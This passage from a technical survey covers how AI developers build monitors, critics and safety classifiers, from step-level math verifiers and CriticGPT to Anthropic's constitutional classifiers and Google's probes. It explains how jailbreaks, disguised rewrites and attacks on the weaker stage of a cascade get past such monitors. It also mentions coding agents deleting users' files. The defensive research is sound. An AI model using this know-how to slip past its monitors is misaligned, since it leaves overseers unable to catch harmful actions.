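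By 2025, developers could use a large language model as a monitor by describing the failure it should catch. The GPT-5.1 monitor that Ning and colleagues tested worked this way. It did not need thousands of labeled examples to learn what a harmful action was, but it still missed many misaligned actions and raised many false alarms.

Large models also make it cheaper to collect training data. Redwood had to pay people to label every paraphrase because it had no program that could do so reliably. A current model can write and label many such examples, as long as it understands the failure. The team argued that such a model should be the classifier, and this still holds if the developer can afford to run it on everything. If not, the developer can use the model's labels to train a cheaper monitor, although that monitor may inherit the model's mistakes.

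Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, and Ryan Greenblatt looked back on the project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. Shlegeris said that it had gone "surprisingly badly" and that the team should have started with something much smaller. He had asked a researcher at Anthropic whether the paper had helped with the company's later classifiers for dangerous requests, and learned that it had little influence. Greenblatt had the impression that Anthropic's simpler methods had worked well enough without elaborate attack tools. He still wanted somebody to build good datasets for a general monitor of blatant safety violations by AI systems, and to make that monitor hard to fool.

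## Critics trained to find errors in mathematics and code

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may consist mostly of correct steps, and a faulty program may differ from a working one by a few characters. Two experiments at OpenAI shaped how researchers train monitors to find such errors. In the first, people labeled errors that a model had made, and in the second, people inserted errors deliberately.

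### Labeling convincing wrong answers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor to check solutions to competition mathematics problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions one step per line. People labeled the steps as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous), usually stopping at the first negative step. The training data contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

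The monitor, a step-level verifier, learned to predict the label of each step. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with 20 steps, each 99% likely to be right, scores 82%. For comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained a second monitor only on whether the final answer was right. Its training labels didn't show where a solution went wrong, and they counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the step-level verifier chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it chose one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The second monitor did only slightly better than picking the most common answer.

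Labels were expensive, and labeling obvious errors would have taught the verifier little. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated this procedure ten times:

1. The generator wrote many solutions to each problem, and a program found those with a wrong final answer.
2. The current verifier scored these solutions, and people labeled the ones it rated highest.
3. The team retrained the verifier on all the labels so far.

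*Let's Verify Step by Step* called the chosen solutions convincing wrong answers. Hard-example mining can select mislabeled examples instead of hard ones, but here the wrong final answer was independent evidence that the solution contained an error. Only 13% of the solutions labeled in these rounds reached the correct final answer, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct, so the verifier still trained on many correct steps.

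Testing this strategy against random selection with human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large verifier in place of human labelers to train smaller models, which had been pretrained with about 200 times less computation. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labeling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. The researchers fitted a straight line to performance against the amount of labeled data for each strategy and, from the slopes, estimated that targeted labeling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

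The largest targeted dataset gave slightly worse results than its trend line predicted, perhaps because it used a fifth of the available solutions and so included less useful ones. Retraining the small verifier between rounds, as the team had done with the large one, made the process unstable and did not improve results.

Developers building a monitor for the coding agent would need a substitute for the answer check. They could, for example, look for sessions after which the user restored a deleted file. Reviewers could then start with the sessions that the monitor had scored as safest.

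### Inserting bugs into working code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic, which is a monitor that describes errors in words. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that read code written by ChatGPT and commented on particular passages. Most of its training data came from this process:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
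2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

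The contractors in Redwood's story project also wrote failures to fool a monitor, but they sometimes disagreed about whether an injury had happened. Here the contractor knew what was wrong with the code and could easily see whether a critique mentioned it. Contractors agreed less often when they compared critiques of unaltered code. In an automated evaluation, critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs.

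On Python code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs, which were only those that somebody had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. These bugs were easier to find and less severe than the inserted ones, so the test did not show how well the critic found errors that people overlook.

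McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, most of which were not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating this much 6% of the time. The critic therefore found real errors that people had missed, but most of the problems it reported were minor or not real.

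CriticGPT invented problems in its critiques less often than ChatGPT did but more often than people did, and its developers still considered the rate quite high. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems.

A critic that writes freely has no score threshold to adjust. The longer its list of complaints, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure. It makes the critic quote a passage of the code, generates four possible continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic quote another passage, and continues for four rounds. From the 28 critiques this produces, it picks the one with the highest value of

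reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more problems that don't exist. The settings tested produced critiques averaging two to five comments. The best setting for training ChatGPT was unknown, because finding it would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each setting.

### Precision before recall

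OpenAI later built an automatic reviewer for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers bypass a noisy reviewer and then it protects nobody. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making if

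p × S > V + (1 − p) × F,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the further damage done by a false alarm. The comment should therefore appear only if p is above (V + F)/(S + F). With the earlier costs for the coding agent, the threshold was about 0.5%. If a false alarm also costs the equivalent of an hour in lost trust, it rises to 6.4%.

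OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the checkers that grade a model's code during training than from deployed reviewers, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more in training than avoiding false alarms. The training checkers can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer has to guess. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single monitor used for both training and deployment may do both jobs badly.

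Giving the reviewer access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it catch more critical bugs while raising fewer false alarms, which adjusting a threshold can't do. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so Codex and the reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs. The known bugs came from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so this test can't measure bugs that both reviewers would miss.

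Other reviewers strike different balances. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), by the developers of a competing tool, compared several on the same set of pull requests:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 28% | 5% |
| OpenCodeReview, various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |

In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a similar test, none of eight models found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. But lists of known problems are incomplete. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeReviewBench* that each time experts re-examined the same 50 pull requests, they found real problems that earlier passes had missed. If a reviewer reports an unlisted problem, it is counted as a false alarm.

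Zhang and colleagues therefore also used more than 500,000 pull requests to measure whether developers acted on comments. This method and the expert list ranked 11 tools similarly on precision but did not reliably agree on recall. Checking a tool's comments is enough to measure its precision, but measuring recall also requires finding the bugs the tool missed.

### Finding the errors that remain

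Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested monitors on programs that had passed a set of visible tests. Hidden tests showed which ones were defective. This resembles monitoring a reliable agent, because the easy errors are already gone. A GPT-5.6 model caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading. When a flag in any of eight readings counted, the model caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs, so a flag less than doubled the odds that a program was defective.

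Over eight readings, a stronger model from the company whose model had written the programs caught a share of the defects 26 percentage points lower than the first model did. This gap mainly reflected how serious a problem had to be for each model to block a program. The stronger model flagged only 3.3% of correct programs. When Dong also counted minor complaints as flags, it caught 59% of the defects and the first model caught 35%, with false-alarm rates of 34% and 19%.

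The first three groups of models missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in every reading. Two models later judged that the written instructions for 44 of those 57 did not determine what the hidden tests expected. A better critic could not reliably find such errors without more information about what the user wanted.

For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 1,860 steps in solutions to mathematics olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then leading models. Weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. One of the best open step-level verifiers scored 78.3 out of 100 at locating the first error on an older test, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. When used as verifiers, all three models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest at solving the problems, more easily than errors by the other two. Longer reasoning helped verifiers considerably, but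 a majority vote over several short attempts by one model did not.

Stricter instructions make a critic catch more errors but can also make it reject correct proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning or silently filled its gaps. With a set of 12 prompts, including one that told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, one small model identified all but three of 140 errors. But some of these prompts also caused up to 37.3% of correct proofs to be rejected. Combining varied prompts, and accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 judgments were favourable, reduced both missed errors and wrongful rejections.

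Another approach is to make the critic confirm an error before it rejects anything. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker of this kind, which caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. Because the test included only 10 invalid proofs, the checker's true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adds an explicit limit on false rejections, using valid solutions to set the threshold.

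### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared real errors with inserted ones in code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real error made by a language model, and a version in which a program had changed a single operator. Twelve models reviewed each version separately. They missed 28 of 504 real errors (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). A test with only inserted errors would have underestimated the reviewers' miss rate on real errors by a factor of about three.

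Labeling errors also accounted for half of all the apparent misses, because six apparent bugs in the full set of 120 designs turned out to be quirks of the simulator. After removing them, Mahmud found that the models rejected correct designs 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. Even the most accurate models had a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. Some weaker models improved greatly when they had to give their reasons before their verdict.

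Other studies also found that inserted errors were too simple. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from mathematics in which a model asked to insert an error merely confused two variables or misunderstood absolute value. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) attributes earlier detectors' poor performance on real code to the mismatch between synthetic and real bugs. To address this, it trained a detector first on synthetic bugs and then on real ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the best reviewer's F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.85 on synthetic examples to 0.07 on real pull requests. But the real changes were about 20 times as long, so the drop does not show that the bugs were harder.

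Some evidence suggests that inserted bugs can resemble natural ones. An expert judged 27 of 30 inserted bugs in *BuggyMLE* (2026) plausible in real machine-learning projects. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its bugs from natural ones. However, inserted bugs that look plausible to an expert are not necessarily as hard for a monitor to detect as natural bugs, and neither result shows that they cover the same range of mistakes.

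How hard an inserted error is to catch depends on who inserts it and how. Models caught Mahmud's altered operators more easily than real errors, but people found the bugs that McAleese's contractors wrote to fool a critic harder to catch than the natural bugs in that study. Removing the contractors' bugs from the training data made the critic worse on natural bugs too. But those bugs included too few examples of some error types. McAleese and colleagues found that, before the search procedure lengthened its critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

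Training on invented errors can fail even when they closely match a model's own. The invented arithmetic errors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) included 95% to 99% of the errors the models made themselves, yet training on them did not teach the models to correct their own work. Self-correction differs from monitoring, but the result is a reason to test a monitor on natural failures, however realistic its training examples look.

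*BugPilot* (2025) collected accidental bugs by having coding agents add features to existing software and keeping the changes that broke the software's tests. These bugs were harder for models to fix than deliberately inserted ones, and they made better training data for agents that repair code. A developer could collect wrong deletions in a similar way, by giving an agent ordinary clean-up tasks in disposable copies of projects with confusing file names and then comparing the files before and after. Unlike the deletions that Ning and colleagues staged, these would result from real misunderstandings.

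## Production classifiers for dangerous requests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google both monitor conversations with their language models for people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. Hardly any real users ask for such help, so Anthropic had a language model write most of the positive examples for its monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute.

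These monitors have to catch deliberate misuse. Someone whose request is refused can reword it and try again, and may share whatever works. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident isn't trying to get past its monitor, so results against attackers are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch accidents. But in both problems, the cases to catch are very rare, many harmless cases look like them, and a dangerous passage may be a small part of a long record. Anthropic's and Google's methods for handling these difficulties could also work for accidental failures.

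### Examples written from rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describe harmful and harmless content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model trained to help with any request wrote questions in every category.
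2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any accidental refusals. A refusal labeled as a harmful answer would be a wrong label.
3. The team varied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them, and adding known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The meaning stayed the same, so the labels still applied.
4. They added ordinary harmless conversations, which they had collected from contractors instead of from users.

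Anthropic's method needs no real positives, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim's method of expanding a few real spam emails needs at least one. However, Anthropic's method covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to write down. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could extend it to misbehaviour by the AI system itself. For a coding agent, a developer might list deleting files that the user created as harmful and deleting the agent's own temporary files as harmless. The developer would probably not think to list the file named "~" until it had caused an accident.

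An early version of Anthropic's training set contained about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). A balanced set like this needs no class weighting, but it makes the monitor's scores far too high for real traffic. Anthropic dealt with this by running its monitors on public collections of conversations and choosing thresholds that kept false alarms below a set limit. Elkan's correction doesn't solve the problem, because synthetic conversations differ from real ones.

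Performance generally improved with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers. The finished classifiers, based on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, did better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when Sonnet was given written instructions and 32 worked examples. The classifiers worked best when Sharma and colleagues started from a version of Haiku that had not yet been trained to be a safe assistant. That training probably gives a model a broad idea of harm that conflicts with the narrow one in the rules.

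### Why the harmless rules matter

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the synthetic harmless examples, keeping only the ordinary conversations. Including the synthetic ones improved the classifiers' ability to block attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples can help block attacks because the developer sets the threshold to stay within a limit on false alarms. If training on them lowers the monitor's scores for harmless chemistry questions, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms.

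The harmless rules covered three groups: ordinary chemistry, ordinary requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as writing a phishing scam. Phishing counted as harmless because this classifier was only meant to detect chemical weapons. Leaving out any group made the classifiers worse.

Harmless training examples can also be too similar to forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks and "benign" requests in a similar style. Many of the benign requests so closely resembled the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisier, so the team left this data out of the later classifiers. In preliminary experiments, it helped more to find harmless topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked and add rules for them. The developer of a monitor for a coding agent could likewise add rules for the kinds of clean-up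 that cause the most false alarms.

Even with these examples, the later classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier one. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms on such questions. An average over all traffic hides these false alarms because few users ask about advanced chemistry.

An early prototype of the classifiers was hard to break but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Outside testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field. No submission extracted answers to all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. In automated tests, the later classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%.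 They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

### A loss for labels that cover a whole exchange

The first version used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. Anthropic's testers later found that some attacks worked because neither classifier received enough of the conversation. An answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained monitors on the question and answer together.

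The monitor has to judge the exchange while the model is still writing, so that it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges and don't show where the danger begins. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and a simple training method would label every token in them as harmful.

The 2026 system includes a linear probe that reads the activations from all of the guarded model's layers. Cunningham and colleagues trained it as follows:

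1. The probe gives each token a score, the log-odds that the exchange is harmful.
2. At each position t, the method averages the scores of the last 16 tokens. Call this average z̄ₜ. A single token with a strange score now has little effect.
3. Each position gets a weight, wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. This formula is called a softmax. The weights add up to 1, and the positions with the highest scores get most of the weight.
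4. The loss for the exchange is Σ wₜ ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where y is the label of the whole exchange and ℓ is the log loss.

Suppose two training exchanges begin with the same 100 harmless positions. Exchange A then continues with 100 harmful positions, and exchange B with 100 harmless ones. The probe already scores the continuations correctly, giving the harmful one +4 (a probability of 98.2%) and the harmless one −4 (1.8%). The table shows the total loss on the two exchanges for two scores the probe could learn to give the shared opening, ignoring the few positions where the 16-token average includes both parts.

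| Probability of harm given to the opening | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.8% | 2.04 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, the probe does better by giving the opening a 50% probability of being harmful, because half of the exchanges that begin this way are harmful. In use, it would then score an ordinary opening too high. With softmax weights, the probe does far better by giving the opening the correct low score. In exchange A, each position in the opening has only e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, of the weight of a position in the harmful part, so the wrong label on the opening hardly matters.

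The same weights heavily penalise a false alarm. If exchange B has 200 positions and the probe scores one of them at +4 and the rest at −4, the +4 position gets 94% of the weight and the loss is about 3.8, compared with 0.04 under equal weights. The heavy penalty suits a monitor that can interrupt an answer, because one high score is enough to stop the answer.

Focal loss gives more weight to whatever the model gets wrong. The softmax weights do this in harmless exchanges, where the highest scores are the worst mistakes. In harmful exchanges, they give the most weight to the positions that the probe already classifies best. A harmful exchange that the probe misses completely still has a large loss, because the weights always add up to 1. If every position scores −4, the loss is about 4, and training can reduce it by raising the score of any part of the exchange.

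A similar loss could help with long sessions by a coding agent. A reviewer may know that a session ended with lost files but not which of several hundred actions caused this. Weighting the actions equally would train the monitor to flag all of them, including routine steps that also appear in successful sessions. However, the method doesn't guarantee that the probe will find the real cause. If the agent usually apologises after losing files, the probe could learn to detect the apology, which comes too late to prevent the damage.

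Cunningham and colleagues tested the two additions, averaging and softmax weighting, on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break earlier systems. They set every probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Either addition alone reduced the number of missed attacks, and the full probe, which had both, missed the fewest, about 1.4%. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more, and using fewer layers made the probe worse. The new loss also worked better than the first version's, which gradually switched during training from the current score to the highest score so far.

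The probe nearly matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on these attacks, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Like McKenzie and colleagues' probes, it adds almost no computation.

### The cascade

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange but can't refuse anything on its own. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate language-model classifiers.

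Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe would have been unusable if it had refused everything it escalated, but a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation.

An earlier cascade checked every exchange with a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second classifier, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to that classifier. Per exchange, it used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second classifier on everything. Replacing the first model with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces this to 0.055, about an eighth as much, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues reported.

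A cascade also gives attackers a weaker monitor to target. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* warns that an attacker who gets the first monitor to score a request as clearly safe never has to get past the stronger one. On a fixed test set, a cascade can do slightly better than its stronger monitor alone, because the first stage removes some of the second's false alarms. That advantage may disappear once people look for requests that fool the first stage.

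Anthropic tested each version of the system by paying people to attack it. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if the attack extracted answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
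| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fall from 0.019 to 0.005 is encouraging, but it is based on very few successful attacks. Even if the two systems were equally hard to break and each query had the same small chance of success, the newest system would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The tests also differed, because for the two cascades Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the payments and told attackers more about how it would judge their answers.

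Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either the final system or the earlier cascade. But experts outside the programme later broke the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Two different refusal rates

When Anthropic announced the new system, it described the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The earlier figure is the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which was a different kind of measurement. They found that about 19 more of 5,000 conversations were refused when classifiers for chemical weapons guarded the model.

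The rebuilt version of the older design guarded a newer model, and its rules also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It refused 0.073% of traffic in its first week. The new system's rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower. However, the new system refused more traffic than the two intermediate ones, so its main advantage over them is that it costs less to run.

A refusal rate can also differ from a false-alarm rate, because some refused requests may have been dangerous, but the two are close if dangerous requests are as rare as Anthropic assumes. For the coding agent, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would still mean that at most one alarm in six was real.

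### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, which led Google to use such probes in its products. The task is difficult because a programmer who wants to fix a weakness may ask nearly the same question as someone who wants to exploit it.

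The training data therefore included hard negatives, harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. Security experts selected and labeled short examples, such as requests to explain a famous breach or review code for weaknesses. Other examples were synthetic conversations that developed like an attack but never became malicious. Sharma and colleagues had found that near-boundary examples from a language model added noise, and expert labels are one way to avoid it. But Kramár and colleagues did not report training a probe without hard negatives, so their experiments don't show how much these examples helped.

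The training set listed in the paper has 1,928 short attacks, 41 attacks spread over several messages, and only 1,206 ordinary requests. As at Anthropic, these proportions are nothing like those in real traffic, and the choice of threshold has to make up for the difference. Kramár and colleagues measured errors separately on three kinds of data and chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

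- False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50.
- Missed attacks had a weight of 5.
- False alarms on hard negatives had a weight of 2.

Ordinary requests vastly outnumber the other two kinds, so even a small false-alarm rate on them would affect many users. Occasionally flagging a security researcher seemed more acceptable. A single false-alarm rate covering both groups would have depended mostly on how many of each were in the test set.

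The false-alarm rate has a larger weight than the missed-attack rate, but there are far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 people wrongly flagged, while ten points of missed attacks is ten attacks. These count equally under the weights, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

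An earlier version of the paper's method gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows how the weight affected the results for the probe the team eventually selected.

| Error | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
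| Missed attacks over several messages | 39.4% | 26.3% |

Kramár and colleagues considered the miss rates in the first column far too high, so they changed the weight. The developer of a monitor for a coding agent would face a similar choice and could likewise measure false alarms separately for ordinary actions and legitimate deletions.

### Dangerous requests in very long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects. The activations from such long prompts don't fit in a processor's memory, so training a probe on them took 22 times the computing resources of training on short prompts in Google's experiments. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

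The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a prompt contains a harmful request of 1,000 tokens and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request makes up about 0.1% of the average. This probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, and an attention probe missed 88%. The attention probe's token weights have to add up to 1, so many slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones.

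One alternative is to use only the highest score in the prompt, which ordinary code can't dilute. But a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one position in a million had a falsely high score by chance, a 900,000-token prompt would contain at least one such position about 59% of the time. One probe that used maximum scores caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

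The selected probe is a compromise that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens for a similar reason.

| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
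| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The selected probe did almost as well as the one trained on long prompts, without the extra cost. A coding agent's sessions can also be very long, so a monitor tested only on short ones could fail just as badly. The developer would need to test it on full-length sessions, including many harmless ones, because the risk of a false alarm grows with session length.

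Unlike Anthropic's probe, the probe in Google's cascade can both accept and flag prompts on its own. It accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3%. It had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

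### Attacks that adapt to the monitor

Kramár and colleagues also had a language model rewrite harmful requests to disguise them. They counted a rewritten request as a successful attack only if it got past the monitor and Gemini still gave a harmful answer, since the monitor hasn't failed if the disguise removes the danger. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks in this test set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Some probes missed far fewer but raised many more false alarms on harmless prompts.

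Kramár and colleagues concluded that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the monitor, and they cited other research suggesting that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible. Training on additional disguised requests might help the monitor catch those disguises, but attackers can look for new ones.

Google's figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, because Google counted individual requests that passed the monitor, while Anthropic counted only methods that worked on most of its eight questions. An attacker who gets one dangerous answer in five tries would look very successful by Google's measure but might not appear in Anthropic's count.

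## Guard models trained on different mixtures of data

Anthropic's classifiers blocked more attacks when their training data included the right harmless examples. Several experiments from 2026 varied the training data of guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. A developer can largely undo the effect of the proportion of harmful examples in the mixture by moving the guard's threshold. But the mixture also determines which topics and writing styles appear under each label, and moving the threshold won't help if the guard learns to treat a style as a sign of danger.

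### Six ways to handle rare harmful responses

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open language models answer the same 6,000 prompts. Another model judged whether each response complied with a malicious request, and 3.7% of the 41,944 responses did. The positive examples are therefore real model failures, which is unusual in safety data. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious in their original collections, but only 8.5% of all prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

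The team fine-tuned five classifiers on about 29,700 prompt-response pairs. For each classifier they tried ordinary log loss (cross-entropy), weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%, which for undersampling meant discarding about 85% of the harmless pairs.

For each classifier, the team chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to decide between strategies whose recall was within two points. They then set the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the same data. The table shows the chosen strategies' results on 6,998 test pairs. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

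| Classifier | Winning strategy | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 88% | 75% | 1.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary log loss | 76% | 64% | 1.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 75% | 61% | 1.7% |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 76% | 58% | 2.1% |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 72% | 60% | 1.7% |

No strategy was best for more than two classifiers, and undersampling and weighted oversampling were never best. Mishra and colleagues published scores only for the best strategy for each classifier, so the margins are unknown and may have been small. The validation data contained about 190 harmful pairs, so a difference of two percentage points in recall is only about four pairs.

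Choosing by recall may also have unfairly favoured some strategies. Raising the harmful share from 3.7% to 20% multiplies the predicted odds by about 6.5, which increases recall at a fixed threshold even if the classifier ranks the pairs no better. The paper doesn't specify whether the team compared strategies before or after tuning the thresholds.

Training on relevant data clearly helped. Before fine-tuning, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 had 17% precision and 45% recall on these pairs. But if the fine-tuned version kept its error rates at the coding agent's base rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

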